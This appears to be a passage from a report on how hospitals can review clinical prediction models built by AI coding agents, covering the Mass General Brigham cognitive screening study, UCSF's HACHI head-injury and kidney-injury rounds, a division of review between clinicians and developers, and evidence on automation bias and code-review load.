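The word "validation" needs care. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) point out in *PROBAST+AI* that medical researchers usually use it for data that played no part in development, whereas computer scientists use it for the data on which they tune a model. A coding agent logs "validation" scores in the second sense. If one of these scores ends up in the manual, a clinician could mistake the best of thirty tuning results for the result of an independent test.

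The agent must also state in the manual that the model is a research artifact and is not meant for clinical decisions. This is sensible for a prototype, but a hospital can't use the agent's text unchanged when it begins clinical testing. A named person has to rewrite the intended use and take responsibility for it.

### A cognitive screening system that did worse on new patients

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, published a study in January 2026 that compares an autonomous workflow with one led by experts. In both, a language model reads clinical notes and decides whether a patient shows signs of cognitive impairment. Both workflows improved the model's written instructions, or prompt, without training a new model. Experts revised the prompt in one workflow, while five agents revised it in a loop in the other. One agent classified the patients, two looked for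 the causes of missed cases and false alarms, and two turned their findings into a new prompt.

The researchers tuned both workflows on a balanced dataset and tested them on separate patients, 33% of whom had cognitive concerns. HealthDay (2026) gives the F1 scores:

| | Tuning data | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt revised by agents | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Prompt revised by experts | 0.87 | 0.81 |

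The agents did better than human prompt engineering on the data they had worked with, but worse on new patients. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), a web page by the research group behind the study, claims in its subtitle that the agents outperform human prompt engineering. It supports this with the scores from the tuning data and omits the F1 scores for new patients. A reviewer who had only that page would have drawn a wrong, or at least far too confident, conclusion about which prompt to prefer. There were so few new patients that the difference in performance on them may be due to chance.

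According to Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*, the agents' system had a sensitivity of 91% on balanced data and 62% under real-world conditions, where its specificity was 98%. At 62% sensitivity, the 16 missed cases that HealthDay reports would mean that about 42 of the new patients had cognitive concerns and the system found 26 of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for this sensitivity is roughly 47% to 77%.

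CLAI attributes the drop in sensitivity to the change in prevalence and suggests adjusting the threshold and recalibrating. I find this explanation incomplete because sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the condition, so having fewer of them doesn't by itself lower it. The prompt may have fitted the tuning cases too closely, or the new cases may have been harder to recognize. The hospital's error analysis fits the second possibility, since the system performed poorly when a concern appeared only in a list of problems, without a description. Recalibration may also be difficult because the classifying agent gives yes-or-no answers, and a developer would first need a risk score.

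Prevalence affects how much clinicians can trust an alert. CLAI interprets the 98% specificity to mean that clinicians can trust the system when it flags a concern. Among the new patients, about 93% of alerts were correct (26 of 28). In a clinic where 5% of patients have cognitive concerns, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 31 correct alerts and 19 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only 62% of alerts would be correct.

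An independent expert then re-read the cases in which the system and the human reviewers had disagreed. In 7 of the 16 missed cases (44%), the expert judged the system's answer to be clinically appropriate. The human labels were therefore not entirely reliable, and a hospital should have an expert re-read some cases before it accepts a model. But even excluding those 7 patients from the case count raises the sensitivity only to 74% (26 of 35).

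Mass General Brigham also reports that the expert agreed with the system in 58% of all disagreements. This figure probably includes cases from the tuning data, because the test on new patients could not have produced a share that high by itself. That test produced only about two false alarms, so even if the expert had sided with the system on both, the share would have been 9 of 18, or 50%.

Having an expert re-read only the cases where the system and the reviewers disagreed also favours the system, because the expert can re-mark its apparent errors as correct but never sees the cases where both made the same mistake. A fairer check would add a random sample of cases where they agreed and hide from the expert which answer came from the system.

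### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI cover

Two published checklists can help a hospital organize this evidence. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which replaced a 2015 checklist in 2024, lists 27 items for authors to report when they describe how a prediction model was developed or how its performance was evaluated. PROBAST+AI gives people who assess such models 16 questions about development and 18 about evaluation. The questions cover four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis.

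*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used PROBAST+AI, describes what each area of the tool covers. Assessors ask whether the data represent the intended patients, whether each predictor is available when staff will use the model, and how and when the researchers measured the outcome. For the analysis, they look at sample size, missing data, validation, leakage and overfitting. A hospital has to check largely the same things in an agent's work. Moons and colleagues intend the tool for developers, healthcare professionals and ethics boards as well as systematic reviewers, so a hospital can use its 18 evaluation questions to decide whether to accept a model.

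An assessor can only judge what the authors report. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST, mainly to allow comparison with earlier reviews. Its reviewers add that many of the studies lacked details on leakage safeguards, tuning, calibration and thresholds, so a full assessment with PROBAST+AI would mostly have measured poor reporting. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026) provides a scoring system for how completely a study follows the checklist, but a study with a high score may still describe a poor model.

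Both checklists cover traditional regression and machine learning, so they also apply to a model that an agent has built. But neither was designed for an agent that chooses the method, runs the experiments and writes the instructions for use, and no reporting guideline for such agents seems to exist yet. Until one does, a hospital should add its own items. The report should name the agent and the version of its language model, include the agent's standing instructions, and state how many versions of the clinical model it tried, including those it discarded. It should also state who approved the work at each review point, what they changed, and which parts of the instructions for use a person has rewritten.

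## How clinicians and developers divide the work

Some checks on an agent's work need a clinician, some need a developer, and some need both. Hospitals can divide these checks in two ways. In the Aachen prototype, the clinician works directly with the agent, without a developer. In HACHI, a method from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), clinicians and data scientists meet after each round of the agent's work and decide together what to change. No study seems to have compared the two on the same task, and the separate evidence for each is rather limited.

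### The clinician works with the agent alone

The best argument for having clinicians work directly with the agent is that their knowledge reaches the model without passing through someone who might misunderstand it. The clearest example is the warning about chest drains. A model that relies on drains to detect pneumothorax tends to miss it in patients without one. When the clinician raised this, the agent proposed training a drain detector first, and the clinician approved. Zhao and colleagues report that the share of missed pneumothoraces that were in patients without a drain then fell from 84% to 32%. This example may overstate the benefit a little, because chest drains are among the best-known shortcuts in medical imaging and an experienced developer would probably have raised them too.

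The arrangement is also fast. The clinician waited a median of 19 minutes for a first working version on the six simple tasks and 17 minutes on the six complex ones, excluding the time the agent spent waiting for answers. A clinician whose hospital has no developers to spare may have no other realistic way to get a model.

The agent is instructed to use clinical terms and leave out implementation details unless the user asks for them or needs them to understand the result. This makes the conversation easier, but the coding errors that Wu and colleagues found in the eye study were implementation details. A clinician who doesn't know that a filter can use the wrong inequality has no reason to ask about it.

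After trying the prototype, the six clinicians in the user study rated ten statements on a five-point scale. All six found communication efficient, and they generally felt they could take a more active part than when working with human programmers. But according to the results section, three of the six said the models would need extensive external testing before clinical use. The paper's abstract reads as if all six had said so.

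A unanimous answer from six people is weak evidence. If 54% of all such clinicians found communication efficient, all six in a sample would still say so about one time in forty. The clinicians also worked with datasets that the researchers had already loaded and described, so they never had to deal with test patients or badly linked records.

Zhao and colleagues did not compare the prototype with a conventional team. They explain that about 90% of programmers now use AI coding tools every week, which makes it hard to form a control group of developers who don't. Hospitals can do without that control group, because they need to know whether a clinician with an agent builds a worse model than a clinician and a developer with the same agent. A study could test this even if every developer uses AI.

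### A mixed team reviews each round

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, describe HACHI, which is short for Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments. It builds small models that a doctor could apply at the bedside. Each model is a short list of yes-or-no questions about the patient, and each answer raises or lowers the predicted risk. The agent finds the questions by reading clinical notes:

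```
agent, during a round:
    list the key phrases in each patient's notes
    find the phrases most strongly associated with the outcome
    turn them into candidate yes-or-no questions
    answer each question for every patient
    swap a question in the model for a candidate
        if this raises the validation AUROC
    repeat the search (10 times in both studies)

team, after the round:
    examine the questions, their weights, the agent's answers
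        and the patients the model got wrong
    change the instructions, the patients or the code
       [PEOPLE: decide whether to run another round]
```

This agent does less than the one in Aachen. It proposes and answers questions and calls statistical tools, but it doesn't rewrite the training code. The studies therefore show how a team reviews variables, patients and results, but not how well the same team would review code written by an agent.

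A mixed team is useful because people with different knowledge see the same results while there is still time to change the data. Review doesn't seem to take long. In both studies, the teams spent one to two hours per round on review and feedback, and three or four rounds were enough. The data scientists also worked between meetings, turning the feedback into new instructions for the agent or changes to the code, according to a January 2026 preprint of the paper by Feng, Kothari and colleagues.

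The team for the head-injury study consisted of one paediatric emergency doctor, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists. UCSF's announcement, *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026), leaves out most of the team because it describes a division of work between AI and clinicians.

### Four rounds on head injuries in children

A CT scan can show a brain injury in a child who has hit their head, but it exposes the child to radiation. Emergency doctors often use the PECARN rule, a short list of signs and symptoms, to decide whom to scan. It misses few injuries but leads to many unnecessary scans. The UCSF team wanted a model with fewer false alarms and a similar length, so they settled on five questions. They collected the notes of 400 children with a traumatic brain injury and 400 without from the emergency departments at the Oakland and Mission Bay campuses.

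From the start, the team guarded against leakage by using only the history and examination section of the doctors' notes and only the triage and nursing notes timestamped before the CT scan.

In the first round, the model reached an AUROC of 0.92, which surprised the team. Two of its five questions were suspicious. One asked whether the note mentioned a score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, whatever the score was. This reflects how staff write notes rather than how the child is doing. Another asked about a "brain bleed" and had a weight of 1.74, so a yes multiplied the odds of brain injury by e^1.74, or about 5.7. But doctors usually learn of a bleed from the CT scan, and the model was meant to help them decide whether to order one.

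The team found two causes in the records. Half of the patients concerned had come from another emergency department with a diagnosis or scan results already in hand. In other cases, notes that had passed the timestamp filter still mentioned scan results. The team had the agent remove both groups, which left 304 of the 400 cases, and told it to ask only about the patient. The paper credits the whole team with spotting the problem and doesn't say who saw it first. Knowing when doctors learn of a bleed takes clinical knowledge, and tracing the transferred patients took someone who could search the data.

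In round 2, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.90, but the new model was better. The first model had scored 0.92 partly because the notes it was given contained the answer, and it scored only 0.88 on the cleaned set of patients. An agent that compared 0.90 with 0.92 and kept only improvements would have discarded the correction. So whenever the set of patients changes, someone has to score the old model again on the new set.

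The team next objected that some weights had the wrong sign. In the model, a normal Glasgow score in a child aged two or older multiplied the odds of brain injury by 4.5, although a normal score should lower them. The paper attributes the remedy to the data scientists, who suggested that the agent select a question only if its weight had the sign the language model predicted on medical grounds.

This remedy removes the odd variable without explaining why its sign is unexpected. For example, staff may record a normal score more carefully when a child worries them, and the same habit could affect other questions whose signs look right. The remedy also relies on the language model's expectations, so a clinician should at least approve the list of expected signs. The first model had a similar oddity, in that being free of seizures tripled the odds of injury, but the objection to signs appears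 in the paper only after round 2. Reviewers may have missed the earlier oddity because the first model had two more obvious problems.

In round 3, the AUROC stayed at 0.90 and all five questions made clinical sense. The team could have stopped there, but they also checked each campus separately and found an AUROC of 0.93 at Oakland and 0.71 at Mission Bay. Three quarters of the patients came from Oakland, so the overall figure had hidden the weak result at Mission Bay.

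The model depended heavily on loss of consciousness, which separated injured from uninjured children well at Oakland but not at Mission Bay. This difference made clinical sense to the team because Oakland is a trauma referral centre that receives more serious and more carefully selected cases. The team decided to give the two campuses equal weight in training.

**Round 4.** The AUROC rose to 0.91 overall and 0.86 at Mission Bay, and stayed at 0.93 at Oakland. The January preprint gives 0.80 for Mission Bay instead, although the model's questions and weights are the same in both versions. Either figure is an improvement on 0.71, but its size is uncertain. This is the final model, in which each answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

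```
log(odds of brain injury) = constant
    + 1.58 × lost consciousness
    + 0.73 × altered mental status
    + 0.25 × headache
    + 0.08 × head trauma
    − 0.22 × normal gait
```

Losing consciousness now multiplies the odds by about 5, down from about 77 in round 3, so the model depends less on a sign that worked mainly at Oakland. The question about head trauma puzzled the team, since every child was there because of a possible head injury. When they read the agent's answers, they found that about 5% of the children had only a suspected injury that nobody had witnessed, as in the case of an abandoned child with no known history, so they kept the question.

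From round 2 onwards the AUROC hardly moved, but the number of false alarms seems to have fallen a good deal. The preprint sets each model's threshold to find about 90% of injured children:

| Round | AUROC on the cleaned patients | False alarms per 1,000 uninjured children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 519 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 385 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 251 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 193 |

PECARN, applied to the same notes, gave 444 false alarms per 1,000 and found 94% of the injured children. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because PECARN's creators aimed for the highest possible sensitivity and did not design it to work from written notes. The estimates are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from 125 to 490 false alarms for round 2 and from 117 to 455 for round 4, so the improvement between rounds could be chance.

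The final scores are probably somewhat optimistic as well. The team's review page shows held-out test results after every round, and the team decided what to change after seeing results like these. By round 4, the test patients were serving as a validation set. The study reports no test on a later group of children whose data the team had never seen.

### Kidney injury after surgery

In the second HACHI study, an anaesthesiologist, a data analyst and two data scientists built a ten-question model to predict which adults would develop acute kidney injury within seven days of general surgery. They used notes written before the operation, from 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who didn't. They then tested the models on patients from a later period, April to December 2024.

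| Round | AUROC, original period | AUROC, later period | What the team changed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | Nothing |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 | Added risks from the operation itself; asked for more specific questions |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 | Required precise definitions; suggested medications |

In round 1, the agent looked for characteristics of the patient, as its default instructions specified. The team noticed that the type of surgery often matters more, and the clinician suggested further risk factors, such as the length of the operation and whether the patient came from intensive care. Checking the code or the data would not have revealed this gap, because the agent had followed its instructions at every step.

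Before round 3 the team worried that two doctors might answer the same question differently, so "high-risk surgery" became major or high-risk surgery, with examples such as an expected blood loss of more than 500 millilitres. Feng and colleagues suggest that the precise wording improved performance, but the slight fall in AUROC in the later period doesn't support this. The better reason for the change is that doctors can apply the questions more consistently. The clinician also suspected that patients' regular medications would help, but none of the ten final questions is mainly about a drug, so clinicians' ideas need testing as much as the agent's do.

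The final model was better than an established risk score for general surgery, which reached 0.64 to 0.66 in the original period and 0.67 in the later one. The final model is still not very selective, because at a threshold that finds 92% of the kidney injuries, it also flags 69% of the patients who don't develop one.

Neither study had a control group in which the agent continued without the team. As a partial substitute, the preprint reports that letting the agent search for longer within a round did not significantly raise the validation AUROC, which suggests that more computing time alone would not have produced the later gains. We don't know whether another team would have found the same problems, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the team's expertise. They provide a checklist of common failures, covering data, variables, outcome, and training and evaluation,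 so that a review depends less on who conducts it.

### Putting a number on human decisions

In February 2026, Pulavarthy, Yin and colleagues at Indiana University published *Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction*, which estimates how much human guidance improved their entry to the healthcare part of AgentDS, a data-science competition held in October 2025. An agent did the routine work on models to predict readmission within 30 days, future emergency costs and readiness for discharge. Human analysts stepped in to choose variables, text-processing methods and types of model. The entry came fifth in healthcare, and the paper attributes a gain of 0.065 in F1 to human decisions.

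To get this figure, the researchers replaced their own decisions, one type at a time, with what they judged the agent would have done, and measured how far the score fell. No separate team or agent did the tasks without their help.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It lists five types of decision with gains of 0.041, 0.015, 0.014, 0.010 and 0.008, which add up to 0.088, but it reports a total gain of 0.065. The researchers write that the gains compound, but a total smaller than the sum means the decisions' effects must partly overlap. For the discharge task, the full model scores 0.785 in the table of results with decisions undone and 0.732 elsewhere, although both are cross-validation results.

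The largest single gain was in the discharge model, whose score rose from 0.49 to 0.67. The agent's first version used only the type of ward and the reason for admission. The agent then proposed feeding ten days of raw vital signs into a neural network, but the analysts told it to use summaries such as averages and trends instead. Pulavarthy and colleagues attribute the whole rise of 0.18 to this decision. But the first version used no vital signs, and the researchers give no score for the agent's own proposal, so nobody can tell how much the analysts' choice added.

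The analysts worked in a department of biomedical engineering and informatics, and the paper doesn't identify a practising clinician among them, which may have mattered. The most important variable in the discharge model was the average length of the daily notes, and the researchers took this as support for their approach. The UCSF team, by contrast, had rejected a question about note-writing for head injuries because it described the staff and not the patient. Note length might be a reasonable signal for discharge, but someone who writes such notes should have considered why it predicts so well and whether it would at another hospital.

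In *AgentDS Technical Report*, the competition's organizers, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), ran three agent tools on the same tasks without human help. Scores depend on rank, and an entry that came first on every task would get 1. In healthcare, two of the tools scored 0.699 and 0.584, while the Indiana entry scored 0.843. This fits the claim that human guidance helps, but the tools had ten minutes per task, while the Indiana group put 10 to 15 hours of human work into each. The data were also synthetic, and the organizers had designed the tasks so that standard methods would do poorly. They acknowledge that the competition did not allow a controlled experiment on collaboration.

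Human involvement did not guarantee a good result either. Across all six industries in the competition, the three tools would have placed 9th to 11th among 29 teams, even though every team could use AI. This is partly because teams received zero for any task they skipped. Some teams found that the agents' elaborate variables lowered their validation scores, and others chose a model with a slightly lower validation score because they suspected overfitting. These are developers' judgements that a clinician working alone would probably not make.

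The 0.065 figure is therefore best read as one team's estimate of its own usefulness. The HACHI studies lack a control group, but they are more informative about the division of work because they record what the team noticed and what happened when the team acted on it.

### Who should review what

The table assigns each decision to the person who can recognize a mistake in it. "Both" means that checking the decision properly requires the clinician and the developer.

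| Stage and decision | Reviewer | Reason | What software can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: patients, outcome, intended use, worse error | Clinician | The missing surgical risks in the kidney study were a clinical gap, and the agent had followed its instructions | Whether every entry is present |
| Specification: primary metric and evaluation function | Developer | A clinician can state a preference but can't confirm that the code measures it | Whether perfect predictions score better than shuffled ones |
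| Data: accuracy of the labels | Clinician | Someone has to read charts and decide who had the disease | Which charts are most likely to contain errors |
| Data: what staff knew at the prediction time | Both | The "brain bleed" leak took medical knowledge to recognize and a search of the records to explain | Whether the model uses variables labelled as late, as in LeakBench |
| Data: shortcuts | Both | The clinician can name a suspect, and the developer can measure and reduce its influence | How closely predictions follow the suspected feature |
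| Code: filters, splits and formulas | Developer | The errors in the eye study left the main results looking normal | Patient counts before and after each step |
| Analysis: choice of the final version | Developer | The highest validation score may be luck | How often the runner-up wins on resampled patients |
| Model: variables and the direction of their effects | Both | The clinician knows which direction to expect, and the developer can look for the cause of a wrong sign | Whether signs match a list the clinician has approved |
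| Model: results by hospital and patient group | Both | Explaining the campus gap took clinical knowledge, and closing it took a change to the training | The score for each group |
| Model: calibration | Developer | Predicted risks can be wrong even when the ranking is good | Predicted against observed frequencies |
| Model: operating threshold | Clinician | It trades missed patients against false alarms | Both counts at several thresholds |
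| Manual: advice to users | Clinician | Users will act on it | Whether its numbers match the saved predictions |
| Acceptance for clinical testing | Both, and a clinical safety officer where the rules require one | Each can know of a fault that the other can't see | Whether all the signatures are there |

The agent can do the work, such as proposing a threshold or drafting the manual, but the person in the second column has to be able to reject it and give a reason. For the entries marked "both", the clinician and the developer also need to talk to each other. If they each sign a form on different days, the clinician may assume that the developer checked where the "brain bleed" variable came from, and the developer may assume that the variable is medically sound.

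### Decisions that nobody can review without a developer

When a clinician works with the agent without a developer, nobody is qualified to review the four rows marked "Developer". Nobody can confirm that the evaluation function measures what the clinician asked for, that the filters keep the right patients, that the winning version is really better than the runner-up, or that about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. The clinician can still see the scores, but a model can score well despite any of these errors.

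When a clinician works without a developer, the rows marked "both" lose one of their two reviewers. A clinician alone might well have objected to the "brain bleed" question, but would then have had to ask the agent where the leak came from and trust its answer. The agent's fix also needs review. The clinician in Aachen could see that the model relied less on chest drains afterwards, but could not judge whether a simpler method would have worked as well or whether the model had lost useful information.

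Software can do part of this review by giving clinicians warnings they can read, such as that one filter removed 184 eyes or that two versions of a model are too close to tell apart. But someone has to write these checks, decide which ones a project needs and confirm that they run on the right files. If the agent does all of this itself, its checks may rest on the same misunderstanding that caused the error. A second agent is also an imperfect substitute, since language models that audited finished projects missed some faulty work and flagged some sound work as faulty.

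A hospital without its own developers could bring one in for two tasks, approving the specification and reviewing the code before the final test. The developer should also return whenever the clinician finds something that doesn't make sense, because fixing it may take more than rewording a request. The head-injury team had to change which patients were included, the selection rule and the training weights. This work would probably take longer than the one to two hours per round that HACHI's teams needed, because their data scientists had built the software themselves, while an outside developer would have to read unfamiliar code that an agent had changed up to thirty times.

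## How reliably human reviewers find errors

A reviewer with the right knowledge can still miss a fault. The head-injury team, for example, noticed that the "brain bleed" question was odd but may have overlooked an equally odd question about seizures in the same model. It is hard to say how often this happens, because we found no study in which clinicians or developers were asked to approve an agent-built clinical model containing known faults. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors who received wrong advice about a patient, people who checked AI-written analyses, and programmers who reviewed code.

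### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it wrong. In the best-known measurement, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures don't apply directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

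Bad advice from people may do as much damage as bad advice from AI. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors advice written entirely by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice lowered the doctors' accuracy whichever label it had. A developer's reassuring note could therefore mislead a clinician as easily as one from an agent.

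AI errors can mislead even physicians trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. Physicians given a version of ChatGPT to which deliberate errors had been added scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given an error-free version.

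*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines when physicians defer to an AI system. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Overall, the advice raised the share of correct answers from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician abandoned the correct answer. In 15 of the 17, the physician believed that at least one source supported the AI's answer.

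The physicians themselves judged which answers were supported, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may also have been to harder questions. The finding is still a warning for anyone reviewing an agent's plan. For example, a genuine citation to one of the published models that used diagnosis codes could make a plan with the same leak look sound.

Some studies find much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations and misled the reader in 12 of those 120. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), reports that automation bias occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure made its effects more severe but not more frequent, although there were too few cases to be sure about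 the frequency.

Total harm depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often people follow it. In the tests by Stoisser and colleagues, several agents misread about half of the ambiguous requests. If reviewers missed only 10% of those mistakes, about one ambiguous project in twenty would still go ahead with the wrong target.

Reviewing a model during development differs from reading a case in ways that could make errors easier or harder to find. The reviewer can take hours, ask for another run and consult a colleague. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A filter in unfamiliar code is probably harder for a clinician to verify than a mammogram. A missed fault also affects every patient on whom staff use the model, rather than just one.

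### People who check AI-written analyses

The closest equivalent to a clinician approving an agent's work is a study of marketing and sales professionals. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten of them, none with programming experience, to find the flaws in eight AI-written analyses of sales data. Participants saw a plain-language description and no code, as in the Aachen prototype. Each task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

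The participants found no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Only five of the ten participants noticed this, although it takes no technical knowledge to do so. They were worse at noticing what was missing. Nobody named a variable that the AI should have added to its sales model, and most didn't notice that it had ignored holidays when explaining peaks in sales.

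The same weakness would matter in a clinical specification, where a clinician may object to a wrong outcome definition but not notice that the prediction time is missing. A fixed list of entries, each of which needs an answer, therefore helps. Virk and Liu found some support for this in a second survey with 18 participants. When the researchers divided the AI's description into separate steps, eight of nine people noticed the single price. When they also listed two alternatives for each step, only four of nine did. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, so more information can distract as well as help.

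The participants were small groups of paid volunteers with no stake in the results, and a clinician who will use the model may read more carefully. But the test was easier than real review in one respect, because Virk and Liu had checked that every description matched the code. An agent's summary can leave out a crash or a dropped group of patients.

People who can program miss errors for different reasons. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) found that most of the scientists interviewed were confident they could verify generated code. Some checked the code by reading the AI's explanation of it, but the explanation can contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

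In an older experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested whether an AI review helps professional developers. They planted 48 faults in 12 short programs, and 29 developers wrote 72 reviews. Some started without an existing review, others with one by ChatGPT, and others with one that was presented as automatic and listed every planted fault.

In one experiment, developers who reviewed code with ChatGPT's help kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it had mentioned. They found more minor problems than developers who worked without help, but no more serious ones. Even the complete list saved no time, because developers had to check each comment against the code. Current AI reviewers are better than the one in this experiment, but a developer who starts from an AI's list may still neglect the rest of the code.

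### Review load

Reviewers also miss more when they have too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

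The company did not reach the target until the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 (baseline) | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

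The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each person's careful review therefore stayed about the same but had to cover more work.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They add that the reversal rate misses many defects. It would probably also miss the kind of fault that matters most in a clinical model. The filter that dropped 184 eyes caused no crash and barely changed the main result, so nobody would have had a reason to reverse it.

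People on other software projects report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written changes became common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that AI review solves this problem. Its interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to read.

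A hospital won't have thousands of pull requests, but one Aachen cycle produces thirty versions of a model in about fifteen hours. If a hospital orders ten such models a year and still has one developer, it could end up with the same silent approvals.

### When a second reviewer helps

Adding a reviewer is the obvious remedy, and the simplest calculation makes it look very effective. If each reviewer finds 70% of faults, and missing a fault doesn't make a colleague any more likely to miss it, the share that everyone misses is:

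```
one reviewer      0.30                 = 30%
two reviewers     0.30 × 0.30          =  9%
three reviewers   0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30   =  2.7%
```

People with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose a project has 75 technical faults and 25 clinical ones. A developer finds 70 of the technical faults but can't recognize the clinical ones. A clinician finds 70% of the clinical faults and none of the technical ones.

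| Reviewers | Technical faults missed | Clinical faults missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Two developers | 0.3 | 25 | about 25 |
| One developer and one clinician | 5 | 7.5 | about 13 |

Each developer finds 70% of all faults, as in the simple calculation, but adding a second developer only reduces the number missed from 30 to about 25. Adding the clinician instead helps far more, even though the clinician finds fewer than 18 faults in total, because the developer would have missed all of them.

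Language models show a similar pattern. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors in total. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors combined, and replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest other model, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models. The paper has a single author, and some of the review records can't be verified.

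Two people who review separately can also estimate how many faults are left. Suppose one developer finds 12 faults and another finds 10, with 8 in common. The second developer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds, so the second developer's 10 faults are probably about two thirds of the total, which gives 15. Together they found 14, so about one remains. This works only if the two don't tend to miss the same faults. In the example with 100 faults, two developers would find almost all the same faults and conclude that none were left, while 25 clinical faults remained in the model.

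### How to design a review point

A process should schedule human review at a few points where it can make a difference. A developer with four hours can spend eight minutes on each of thirty runs or an hour on each of four stages: specification, data, code and finished model. No trial seems to have compared these arrangements, but eight minutes is too short to trace a filter through unfamiliar code. These reviews should also be mandatory. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most changes that people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review.

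Software checks should come before the human review, as long as they don't narrow what the reviewer reads. The best evidence that automatic warnings help is a trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and a traffic light showing how three other language models rated the advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the same physicians received both aids, the trial can't separate their effects.

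Tufano and colleagues' result suggests a sensible order for reviewing code. The developer can start with the output of fixed checks, such as patient counts before and after each filter, then read the filters, formulas and evaluation code, and only then open any comments from an AI reviewer. This order lets the comments add to the developer's findings without determining where the developer looks.

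The common advice that reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the machine's has weaker support than one might expect. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of combining clinicians and AI in diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors in that trial did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered before seeing the AI's answer, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of 48 cases.

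Even so, making a judgment before seeing the agent's results takes little effort and leaves a record. If the specification already contains the clinician's estimates of how many patients should qualify and how many should have the outcome, anyone can see when the agent's counts differ, even if the agent's explanation later persuades the clinician.

At least one reviewer should be someone who did not direct the work. The person who wrote the request may read the specification as saying what they meant, even where it doesn't, and may have adopted the agent's assumptions after hours of working with it. United States medical device rules used to require such an independent reviewer. The argument for independence is plausible, but no experiment on clinical models seems to have tested it.

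*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a stricter form of independence for companies that develop advanced AI. An outside auditor picks a piece of work, and the people responsible have to explain it without AI help. If they can't, development of that piece stops until they can. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, but a hospital could try a small version by asking the developer to explain each patient filter to a colleague before signing.

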